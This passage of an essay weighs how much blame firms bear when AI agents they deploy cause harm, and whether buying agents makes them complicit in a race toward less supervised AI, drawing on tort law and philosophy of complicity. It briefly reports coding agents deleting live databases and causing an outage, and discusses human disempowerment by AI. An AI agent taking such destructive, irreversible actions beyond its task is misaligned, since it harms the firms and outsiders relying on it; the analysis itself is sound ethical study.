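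If courts and customers reasoned like this, a buyer could reduce its share of the blame by giving an agent a vague goal and leaving the method to it. That would reward buyers for being less careful, and *Governing AI Agents* warns that designers and operators may cite an agent's autonomy to escape liability. But Carro and Lagnado compared a user who chose the method with one who left it open. They did not test the decision that matters most here, which is whether to restrict the AI's access. Participants might have blamed a firm much more if it had given the AI the passwords to the accounts.

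### The firm and its employees

Blame for an accident often falls on the person nearest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who serves as a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over, and so protects the system's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make mistakes, but other people had made those mistakes likely. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the steam generators, and the operators relied on readings that misled them. Managers had also chosen not to shut the reactor down to repair a clogged pipe that had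 been causing trouble for weeks.

A buyer, whether a person or a firm, can be the nearest human party to a product that a lab designed badly. Elish's argument therefore has some force as a defence of a person running an agent at home. But a firm usually resembles the plant's managers more than its operators, because it chooses the agent, decides where to run it and sets the conditions under which its staff work. For firms, the argument is mostly a reason to look past the employee to the firm, and then to check whether the firm's suppliers misled it.

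The three conditions can give different answers for a firm and its employee. A clerk who must use an agent that an administrator has connected to every account does not control its access, unlike a clerk who has a restricted account but uses the owner's password to save time. Most real cases fall between these two, as when an engineer could have set up a narrower account but had no time before a deadline.

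Managers can't escape blame by leaving such choices to their staff. Thompson notes that strong incentives to finish quickly make people more likely to compromise on safety, and that a competent executive should expect this. Amazon's weekly usage target for Kiro was an incentive of roughly this kind, although nobody has shown that it influenced the engineers involved in the outage. The same reasoning applies to supervision. Tomašev and colleagues argue that firms need to establish how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without becoming too tired. A manager who assigns a clerk far more agents than one person can oversee is partly responsible for the errors the clerk misses.

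American law generally makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence at work, as Nguyen and colleagues explain. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court treated the employer as responsible for the combined 64%. Under this rule, a firm saves no money by persuading a jury that its employee was the careless one. But an employee who uses an agent to destroy evidence is still morally to blame, even if the employer pays for the damage.

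### Harm to the buyer and harm to others

A firm that risks only its own property may be foolish without wronging anyone. Alexey Grigorev, whose coding agent deleted his website's database, mainly put his own work at risk. If the buyer bore the whole $400,000 loss in the illustrative example, its expected loss would be $8,000 a year, and it would have a selfish reason to spend $5,000 on narrower access. Failing to do so would be a business mistake that gave its customers little reason to complain.

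Under Hand's ruling, if leaving a barge unattended would make its owner liable for damage to other vessels, the same carelessness reduces what the owner can recover for damage to the barge. The owner of the *Anna C* could recover all the damage from the collision, which an attendant could not have prevented, but had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The two companies whose workers had handled the ropes bore a third each. By the same reasoning, a buyer that loses its own data partly through a host's fault should be able to recover some of the loss, but not the part due to its own carelessness.

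People outside the firm have a stronger complaint because they did not choose the risk and usually gain little from it. A customer who accepts a discount for dealing with an experimental agent has at least agreed to some risk, but the drivers who arrived to collect rental cars after the PocketOS accident had probably never heard of PocketOS.

The cost test may be too easy on buyers. *The Domain of Torts*, an article on American accident law, argues that courts weigh costs against benefits only when the risky activity has a public benefit. When the benefit is purely private, someone who exposes others to a risk that they do not impose in return must pay for the harm, however valuable the activity is. Suppose narrowing the access would cost $9,000, more than the harm it would be expected to prevent, so the cost test allows broad access. The buyer keeps the saving, while its customers and other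 outsiders still bear $6,000 of the expected harm. According to *The Domain of Torts*, the buyer would owe them compensation if the accident happened, even though broad access was the cheaper choice overall.

This seems fair, and it doesn't have to mean that granting the access was wrong. A buyer can reasonably decide that a risk is worth taking and still have a duty to compensate the people harmed. A buyer that keeps the savings but refuses to pay them deserves blame for the refusal. Public and private benefits are harder to separate. A shop that saves on wages may pass some of the savings on to customers through lower prices, and a hospital's agent may shorten waiting lists as well as reduce costs.

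### Careless buyers who have no accident

Suppose 1,000 buyers grant the broad access in the illustrative example. In a typical year, about 20 will have an accident because of it. Those 20 will face angry customers, lawyers and perhaps newspapers, while the other 980 will probably be pleased to have saved $5,000. Yet all of them made the same decision with the same information. People often judge others by results that were partly outside their control, a problem philosophers call moral luck.

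Buyers who gave their agents broad access deserve the same blame for that decision whether or not an accident followed. Those who had an accident must also compensate victims and repair damage, but the accident did not make their earlier choice more careless. By the same reasoning, a firm that narrowed its agent's access, kept backups and still had an accident should pay what it owes without having to accept that it behaved badly.

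Accidents attract blame because they reveal carelessness that nobody would otherwise have noticed, but they also make that carelessness look more obvious than it was. After a deletion, everyone knows which access key was dangerous, but it may have been one of 300 when the buyer set the permissions. A fair judgement depends on what the buyer knew, or could easily have found out, at that time.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that liability law cannot penalise risky behaviour that causes no provable harm. It can still discourage it beforehand. If every victim recovered the full loss, each careless buyer would face an expected cost of $8,000 a year, and spending $5,000 on narrower access would save it money. This incentive fails when a firm can't pay for the full loss. A shop with only $150,000 to lose faces an expected cost of at most $3,000, so it would save money by leaving access broad.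 The incentive also weakens when each victim's loss is too small to be worth a lawsuit.

A buyer whose agent nearly deletes a live database has been warned that the agent's access is risky. If the buyer leaves that access unchanged, a later accident will be easier to foresee and harder to excuse.

### How to share the blame

When several parties contribute to an accident, each can blame the others. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in writing about government officials. AI agents make it worse because they involve a lab, a product maker and a cloud host as well as the people inside the firm. If each party's contribution excuses the others, nobody is to blame.

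In his later essay, Thompson explains why the common excuse that someone else would have done the same thing fails. If it excused one person, it would excuse all the others too, and an act that many people were willing to commit would be nobody's fault. A buyer therefore can't defend giving an agent an unrestricted account by showing that its competitors grant the same access. Common practice is at most some evidence of what a firm could reasonably have known.

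An accident can have other causes and still have depended on the buyer's choices. Either PocketOS, the buyer, or its host could have prevented the deletion by taking its own precautions.

Compensation has to add up to the size of the loss, but blame has no fixed total to divide. If two clerks must each check a payment and both skip the check, each is as careless as a sole checker who skipped it. Similarly, a lab or host's share of responsibility can reduce the amount a buyer should pay without making the buyer's decision to grant broad access any less careless.

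Suppose an accident costs outsiders $300,000, and a court puts 40% of the fault on the buyer, 40% on the cloud host and 20% on the agent's maker. Under proportionate liability, each party pays only its own share, so the buyer owes $120,000. If the agent's maker is bankrupt, the victims lose its $60,000. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full $300,000 from the buyer or the host, which must then try to recover the others' shares. This protects the victims better but can be harsh on a solvent firm that was only slightly at fault.

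Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. One reason they give is that blame first directed at the machine can end up with the wrong party. In their experiment, 36% of the participants whose answers passed a check assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the company supplying it.

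The 73% figure may overstate the shift, because it rests on the assumption that the supplier should have taken all of the AI's share. It also includes people who simply enlarged everyone else's share in proportion. When the researchers allowed for this, blame still shifted towards the user or the victim in 27% of answers. This matters to buyers because a firm whose staff give instructions to a supplier's agent is often in the user's position. In the data-loss case, the victim managed the shared server and had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. Participants ended up giving the victim 41% of the fault on average. To avoid such shifts, a court or investigator could assess what each firm did before considering how badly the agent behaved.

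Thompson admits that an organisation can do more damage than its members' individual faults would explain. He proposes assigning named people to monitor how the organisation works and correct its weaknesses, so that someone is responsible for later failures. For agents, this could mean an employee who reviews every account's access and has the authority to reduce it. Thompson wants such people to be knowledgeable and independent. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of agents in use would not be independent, and an outside auditor who had never seen the firm's systems might not know enough.

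Several facts should raise or lower the buyer's part.

| | Raises the buyer's part | Lowers the buyer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower access | It was available and took an hour to set up | The product did not offer it, or the agent could not do its task with it |
| Warnings | The buyer had a near miss or ignored the maker's advice | The maker hid or mislabelled what the access allowed |
| Expertise | The buyer has its own security staff | The buyer is a small firm that relied on reasonable defaults |
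| People at risk | Outsiders who did not know about the agent | Only the buyer, or people who knowingly accepted the risk |
| Staff | Targets or workloads encouraged shortcuts | An employee broke a clear rule that was practical to follow |
| Recovery | The buyer had no usable backup | The buyer could restore the data quickly, but another party's failure prevented it |

Among these facts, whether the buyer had an easy way to narrow the access should usually count most, because a buyer who had one can rarely explain why it did not use it. Amazon's share of the blame for the Kiro outage therefore looks large, even though the harm was small. It had expert staff and an existing rule that a second person should approve such changes. PocketOS's share looks smaller, because Railway had not made clear what the key could do. But a company that holds other firms' bookings should know what its stored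 keys can do and keep a recent backup somewhere else, and PocketOS could have done both before it installed an agent.

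## Do purchases make buyers responsible for the autonomy race?

A shop can cap its refund agent's payments, keep good backups and never have an accident, yet still make monthly payments to a lab that is competing to sell agents with less supervision. The shop's own customers aren't harmed, so if it has done anything wrong, it is by helping to fund the autonomy race or by encouraging labs to run it in a particular direction. That accusation fails if the race does no harm, or if a single buyer has no real part in it.

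### Whether the race does harm

Unsupervised agents might be dangerous however slowly labs develop them, or mainly because labs develop them too fast for safety work to keep up, which is Amodei's complaint. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) objects to the autonomy itself. The paper sorts AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, a program prints the model's output. At higher levels, the model chooses how to use its tools, and then whether to take another step. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

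Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face considered how more autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. Some benefits grow too, since an agent that needs less guidance can help with more tasks. But they found no clear benefit in full autonomy, so they favor always keeping some human control.

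Mitchell and colleagues worked from product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Their view of the benefits has also become less convincing, because developers now hand a great deal of work to coding agents that write and run their own code. However, they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and a coding agent confined to a test copy would not meet that definition. By their standard, the same product could be acceptable at one firm and unacceptable at another, depending on the buyer's settings.

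"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" uses a false alarm in 1980 to show why people should stay in control. Computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. This is a good argument for human review of rare, important decisions. It is a much weaker argument for approval prompts on every command, given how many of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous one.

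*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could lose income and influence to AI even if no agent ever malfunctioned. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to paying for labour for over a century. Wages give people money to spend, and the possibility of a strike gives them influence. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose both. The paper argues that this can happen without any firm wanting it, because firms that keep strict human oversight will fall behind competitors that hand decisions to AI, and will eventually disappear. If this is right, buyers contribute to the loss by replacing people with agents, as well as by funding the race.

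This argument rests on incentives, and some of its steps could fail. Governments could tax the profits from AI and share them out, and people who lose their jobs can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies will use their growing wealth to influence policy, and that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to represent its citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give governments and workers more time to adapt.

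Defenders of rapid development can reply that delay does harm too. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the hope that highly capable AI will help with climate change and hunger, and the nearer benefits include agents that assist disabled people or take over dangerous work. Companies also learn how to make agents safer when people use them. After PocketOS lost its database, Railway began to delay deletions ordered by programs, and Anthropic said it released computer use early to learn where it fell short. Competition can also improve safety features, as when Perplexity and Nvidia advertised tighter limits than OpenClaw's.

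These are good reasons to let people use agents but weaker reasons to hurry. PocketOS and its customers suffered the harm that taught Railway its lesson, which Railway could have learned from the customer who had deleted the wrong volume eleven days earlier. Companies also learn best from mistakes that are visible and reversible, and the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be neither. The race plausibly does more harm than good at its current speed, but nobody has shown this, so any blame that buyers bear for it is uncertain too.

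### Whether one purchase changes anything

A lab with a million customers won't redesign its agent to win one more, so the shop could say that refusing to buy would lose it the savings and achieve nothing.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answers the same objection from people who buy factory-farmed chicken. A butcher might order a crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sales, so most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 causes 25 more chickens to suffer. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold should expect each purchase to cause one chicken to suffer on average, the same as if the butcher ordered them one at a time.

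The same reasoning can apply to agents. Suppose a lab loosens its product a little whenever another 1,000 customers ask for fewer approval prompts, and each change adds $500,000 of expected harm to outsiders. One request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a change, so its expected harm is:

1/1,000 × $500,000 = $500

The average harm per request is also $500, since 1,000 requests together cause $500,000 of harm. A higher threshold doesn't change this if the harm grows in proportion. If the lab waited for 10,000 requests and then made a change ten times as harmful, each request would still cause $500 of expected harm. On these figures, a customer who would gain $200 from fewer prompts shouldn't ask for them, but one who would gain $2,000 has a defensible reason to.

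Blaming only the thousandth customer would be a mistake. If exactly 3,000 customers ask, any one of them could have prevented the third change by not asking. If 3,400 ask, none of them could have, because 3,399 requests would have had the same result. A request makes a difference only if the total is a multiple of 1,000, and for someone who knows nothing about the total, the chance of that is 1 in 1,000. Kagan accepts that the argument doesn't apply to someone who knows the total. A customer with reliable information that exactly 3,400 others will ask can join them without changing anything.

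Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people usually know enough to rule out that the expected effect of a purchase equals the average effect. He imagines a seller who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. The seller would print more only if he sold over 18,000, so one extra sale would matter only if it were number 18,001, and his sales have never come close to that. The expected effect of buying a T-shirt is therefore almost zero, even though a threshold exists.

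Budolfson argues that real supply chains work much the same way. Shops throw some meat away, wholesalers keep spare stock, and farmers base the number of animals they raise mostly on other factors, so one shopper's choice doesn't affect the farm. These buffers can be small, as long as people can be confident they exist.

Alastair Norcross, whose version of the threshold argument Budolfson also criticises, replies that such objections fail even against the calculations he and Kagan made. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) asks instead how many people would have to change their behaviour to get past the buffers, and argues that the best reasons for one person not to bother are also reasons for a group not to bother. If 300 hospitals asking together could not persuade a lab to offer narrower permissions, asking would be pointless for all of them. If they could, each hospital would have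 a reason to find out whether the others were willing to join in.

Buying an agent affects the producer's revenue more directly than buying a chicken does. Software doesn't spoil on a shelf, and the lab often bills its customer directly, so a $60,000 contract increases the lab's revenue by $60,000. Budolfson's argument that shoppers who buy one chicken don't really fund the farm, because its revenue would have been the same without them, therefore doesn't apply to a firm that pays a lab for an agent.

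A single buyer affects the lab's revenue more than its decisions about its product. Its managers might read that 49.5% of users have let the agent run some commands without asking, but one more such user wouldn't change that figure. They may also loosen the agent's restrictions for reasons that have little to do with customers, such as a rival's launch.

But Richard's sales stay far below his threshold every month, while demand for agents has been growing, and a growing total eventually passes one threshold after another. An extra request then makes the lab reach the next threshold slightly sooner, by about 14 minutes if 100 requests arrive each day. If the lab reviews its settings only once a month, there is a 1 in 3,000 chance that the review falls within those 14 minutes, in which case the change comes a whole month earlier. On average, the extra request still brings the change forward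 by 14 minutes. This effect is tiny, but it is an effect on speed, which is what Amodei and others object to.

Kagan's argument therefore works well for a lab that follows its customers' requests closely, and Budolfson's for a lab that mostly decides on other grounds. The history of Claude Code suggests that Anthropic paid attention to what many users did, but it doesn't show that each user had close to an average effect. One small customer's effect probably lies between zero and the average.

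### Helping without making a difference

Both sides of this dispute assume that people are responsible only for the difference they can be expected to make. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, rejects that assumption using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and ten thousand other people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will supply the men. One pint gives each man an extra drop, which he won't notice. Nefsky argues that someone who adds a pint can still help relieve the men's thirst, even if their pint makes no difference by itself.

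Not every contribution helps. In another of her examples, two starving hikers find a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by puts in $5 and another puts in $10, enough for three bars. A third has only a quarter, which would be useless. In an earlier summary of her work, published in *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) distinguishes causal contributions that make progress towards an outcome from superfluous ones.

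It also matters whether the outcome is still open. If a machine were going to fill the water cart anyway, adding a pint would do nothing for the men's thirst. Similarly, a request to remove most approval prompts might make a difference while a lab is still deciding, but not once the lab has announced that it will remove them next week. The product histories suggest that labs would have made agents more autonomous whatever any one group of buyers did, but that customers could influence the timing and order of some features. On Nefsky's account, a buyer could therefore help to speed up or shape a release, though it would be hard to say that the buyer helped to cause the race as a whole.

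The obvious worry about this view is that helping seems pointless if the outcome would have been the same without it. *What Is the Point of Helping?* raises this worry in its title. Nefsky's account also does not quantify how strong the reason is. A buyer may have some reason not to help speed up the race but a much stronger reason to save 67 hours of a clerk's time every week.

### Complicity in what labs do

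A person can share responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits, as a getaway driver does for a bank robbery. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) explains and criticises Christopher Kutz's theory that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part, "independently of the actual difference" they make. They must intend to do their part in a shared project. For example, if one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese, each purchase makes sense as part of the picnic.

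Kutz argues that people can't avoid complicity by describing their part narrowly. In one example, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. The engineer may dislike this but is still complicit. In another, a pacifist called Miriam does research funded by the American defence department that will probably lead to weapons. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz argues that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

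An ordinary purchase doesn't pass this test, because it makes sense without the race. A shop that buys an agent to pay refunds would want the same agent if there were only one lab. The shop is more like a grocer who sells wine for a picnic than a friend who joins the picnic. A firm that helps a lab test which approval prompts customers can do without is in a different position, because its part in the trial makes sense only as a contribution to a less supervised product.

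Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people can sincerely believe a flattering description of their own work. She proposes judging whether that description is consistent with the rules and aims of the institution in which they have a role. This test suits a lab's employees better than its customers, who have no such role. Nefsky objects that it is hard to see why making a useless contribution counts as doing one's part. If it counts because it expresses support, holding up a banner would count equally. On that view, a firm could join the autonomy race by praising it without ever buying an agent, so the view doesn't explain what is wrong with buying one.

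In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) require a stronger link between the accomplice and the wrong. They treat complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrongdoing that does or could help to cause it. Its degree depends on factors such as how close the contribution is to the wrong, how often the person makes it and whether they can reverse it. A monthly subscription is a frequent but distant contribution. The buyer can cancel it, but the lab keeps what it has already received.

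*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* presents their account of blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here depends on how freely people acted and what they knew, and badness is how wrong the main act was. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a buyer's responsibility is 0.5, the badness of the lab's conduct is 0.4, and the buyer's contribution is 0.001. If the buyer doesn't share the lab's purpose, its blame is 0.0002. If the buyer scores 0.2 for shared purpose, its blame rises to about 0.1, roughly 500 times as much. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show that a small contributor's blame depends mostly on what it wants to happen.

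| | A shop that subscribes to a refund agent | A bank that will sign a large contract only if the lab removes an approval step |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to choose | It could do without, though rivals' savings put it under pressure | It set the condition itself |
| Knowledge | It probably has little idea how its money or settings affect the product | It knows that the lab will change the product, and its security staff should know the risks |
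| Contribution | Very small and indirect | Perhaps decisive for that one change |
| Shared purpose | None | It wants less supervision, though not necessarily a race |

The shop therefore barely meets Lepora and Goodin's conditions, if at all, and the bank meets them much more clearly. Both conclusions assume that the lab is doing something wrong. If its competition with other labs is only risky, and reasonable people disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk, there may be no wrong for a buyer to be complicit in. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, prefers Lepora and Goodin's account to Kutz's and concludes that ordinary shoppers who buy goods made by exploited workers are complicit in at least two of the ways Lepora and Goodin distinguish. But that trade differs in an important way, because few people doubt that forcing someone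 to work in a collapsing building is wrong.

Whether a buyer is complicit and what the buyer should do are separate questions. Brock, in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, asks separately whether consumers are complicit, whether this makes them culpable, and what they ought to do. Lepora and Goodin think that contributing to another's wrong may sometimes be "the best thing to do in a bad situation", according to a review titled *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*. The reviewer's example is Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews. A hospital that buys an agent to shorten its waiting list has a far easier decision, since the purchase does substantial good and contributes only slightly to the race.

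### What makes a buyer's part larger or smaller

A large buyer can't plausibly say that its purchases make no difference. If a lab changes its product once for every 1,000 customers who ask, and counts each employee of a business as a customer, a company with 5,000 employees on one contract could bring about five changes with a single request. A buffer of the kind Budolfson describes wouldn't reliably absorb a request that large. The company also has more influence before it signs than afterwards, when switching suppliers would mean retraining its staff.

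A buyer's requests can matter more than its spending. Two firms might each spend $60,000 a year on the same agent, while one asks the lab to remove approval prompts and the other asks for a way to confine the agent to certain folders. Only the first firm encourages the lab to reduce supervision. If the lab grants the second firm's request, other buyers can also easily limit the agent's access, which may prevent accidents at their firms.

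Buyers can also influence a lab without asking for anything. If a firm's developers switch off permission prompts, the lab may conclude that the firm wants fewer limits, even if the developers would have preferred narrower permissions. The firm didn't choose that interpretation, so it deserves little blame for the misunderstanding.

A firm that isn't to blame for the problem may still be the right party to correct it. Lawford-Smith's *Unethical Consumption and Obligations to Signal* distinguishes blame responsibility, which rests on culpable involvement in a harm, from task responsibility, which falls on whoever is best placed to do something about it. A firm can tell its supplier why its staff changed the setting and what they wanted instead. This takes about an hour, and a supplier is likely to read such a message from a customer with 5,000 users. A hairdresser with one subscription could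 reasonably decide not to write.

Buyers' responsibility also depends on what they know. In 2024 a firm had little reason to think that its settings would affect a lab's next product. In August 2026 Anthropic justified its new default partly with figures on users' behaviour. Since then, a company that follows its suppliers' announcements could have known that its own behaviour might be used to justify the next change. It could also have read Amodei's September warning about commercial pressure. A small shop has no duty to study such things before buying software, but a bank that employs people to assess its suppliers can hardly claim that it didn't know.

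### Whether buying restricted agents slows the race

A buyer worried about the autonomy race might choose an agent with tight limits. This takes business away from the least supervised products if the buyer would otherwise have chosen an unrestricted agent, but it brings new revenue to the industry if the buyer would otherwise have bought nothing.

Suppose 60 firms are willing to buy an unrestricted agent for $50,000 a year, and labs earn $3 million from them. A lab then introduces a restricted version at the same price. All 60 firms switch to it, and 40 cautious firms buy it too, so revenue rises to $5 million. Labs now have a strong reason to make good restrictions, but they could also spend the extra $2 million on training a more autonomous model. The switch slows the race only if the new incentive has more effect than the extra money.

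Buyers' responsibility for the autonomy race probably depends on how labs sell their products. A lab that sells both restricted agents and agents with broad permissions can use the income from one to develop the other, and a customer who has grown comfortable with the restricted agent may be the first to try a looser one. A supplier that sells only restricted agents has more reason to keep them restricted, though it may still pay a large lab for the underlying model. Buyers can reduce the risk of contributing to the race by asking for lasting limits, such as a contract term that stops the supplier from loosening its default settings without their agreement.

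The answer also depends on which harm the buyer wants to avoid. Mitchell and colleagues favour systems that keep some human control, so by their standard a restricted agent is a clear improvement. It does much less about the problem that worries Kulveit and colleagues. A refund agent with a $50 cap and access to one customer's records at a time can be very safe and still do the work of several clerks. To address that concern, a firm would have to keep people in work and in charge of decisions, and it would lose much of the saving that made the agent attractive.

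### The excuse of competition

Firms that buy agents often have rivals that already use them. A firm might argue that it can't survive without an agent, or that someone else will buy one anyway.

Nefsky discusses a well-known case of the argument that someone else will do it. George, a chemist, can take a job in chemical weapons research that he finds morally troubling, and another candidate will take it if he refuses. Many people think he still has a strong moral reason to refuse. Thompson's reply to officials who use this excuse, that it would excuse everyone equally, supports this view. The excuse is even weaker for software buyers. George's refusal leaves his post open for another chemist, but a shop's refusal does not open a place for another buyer, because a lab can sell as many subscriptions as it likes. The lab therefore has one fewer customer, unless the shop's rivals grow at its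 expense and buy more.

The argument from survival is stronger. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a firm that insists on strict human oversight may lose customers to firms that don't, and its sacrifice would do little good for anyone. That expected loss should be counted among the costs of refusing. But a firm still has to show that competition requires the particular thing it did. Suppose a shop spends $3 to handle each refund, and its rivals have cut their cost from $3 to $1. With 1,000 refunds a week, the shop would save $104,000 a year by matching them. If narrowing the agent's access costs $5,000 a year, the shop still saves $99,000. Competition may be a good reason for this shop to buy an agent, but it is a poor reason to give the agent the owner's password or to ask the lab for fewer limits.

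The excuse would be better for a firm whose rivals gained their whole advantage by removing supervision, such as a trading company that loses every deal while a person checks the price. Such a firm would have to accept the risk or leave that business. Even then, it could support rules for all its competitors, such as a minimum standard for agents that move other people's money, so that careful firms no longer lose business to careless ones. Amodei's plan for labs depends on the same idea. Kulveit and colleagues expect many companies to use their influence against such rules, and a company that does so can't blame its rivals for the lack of them.
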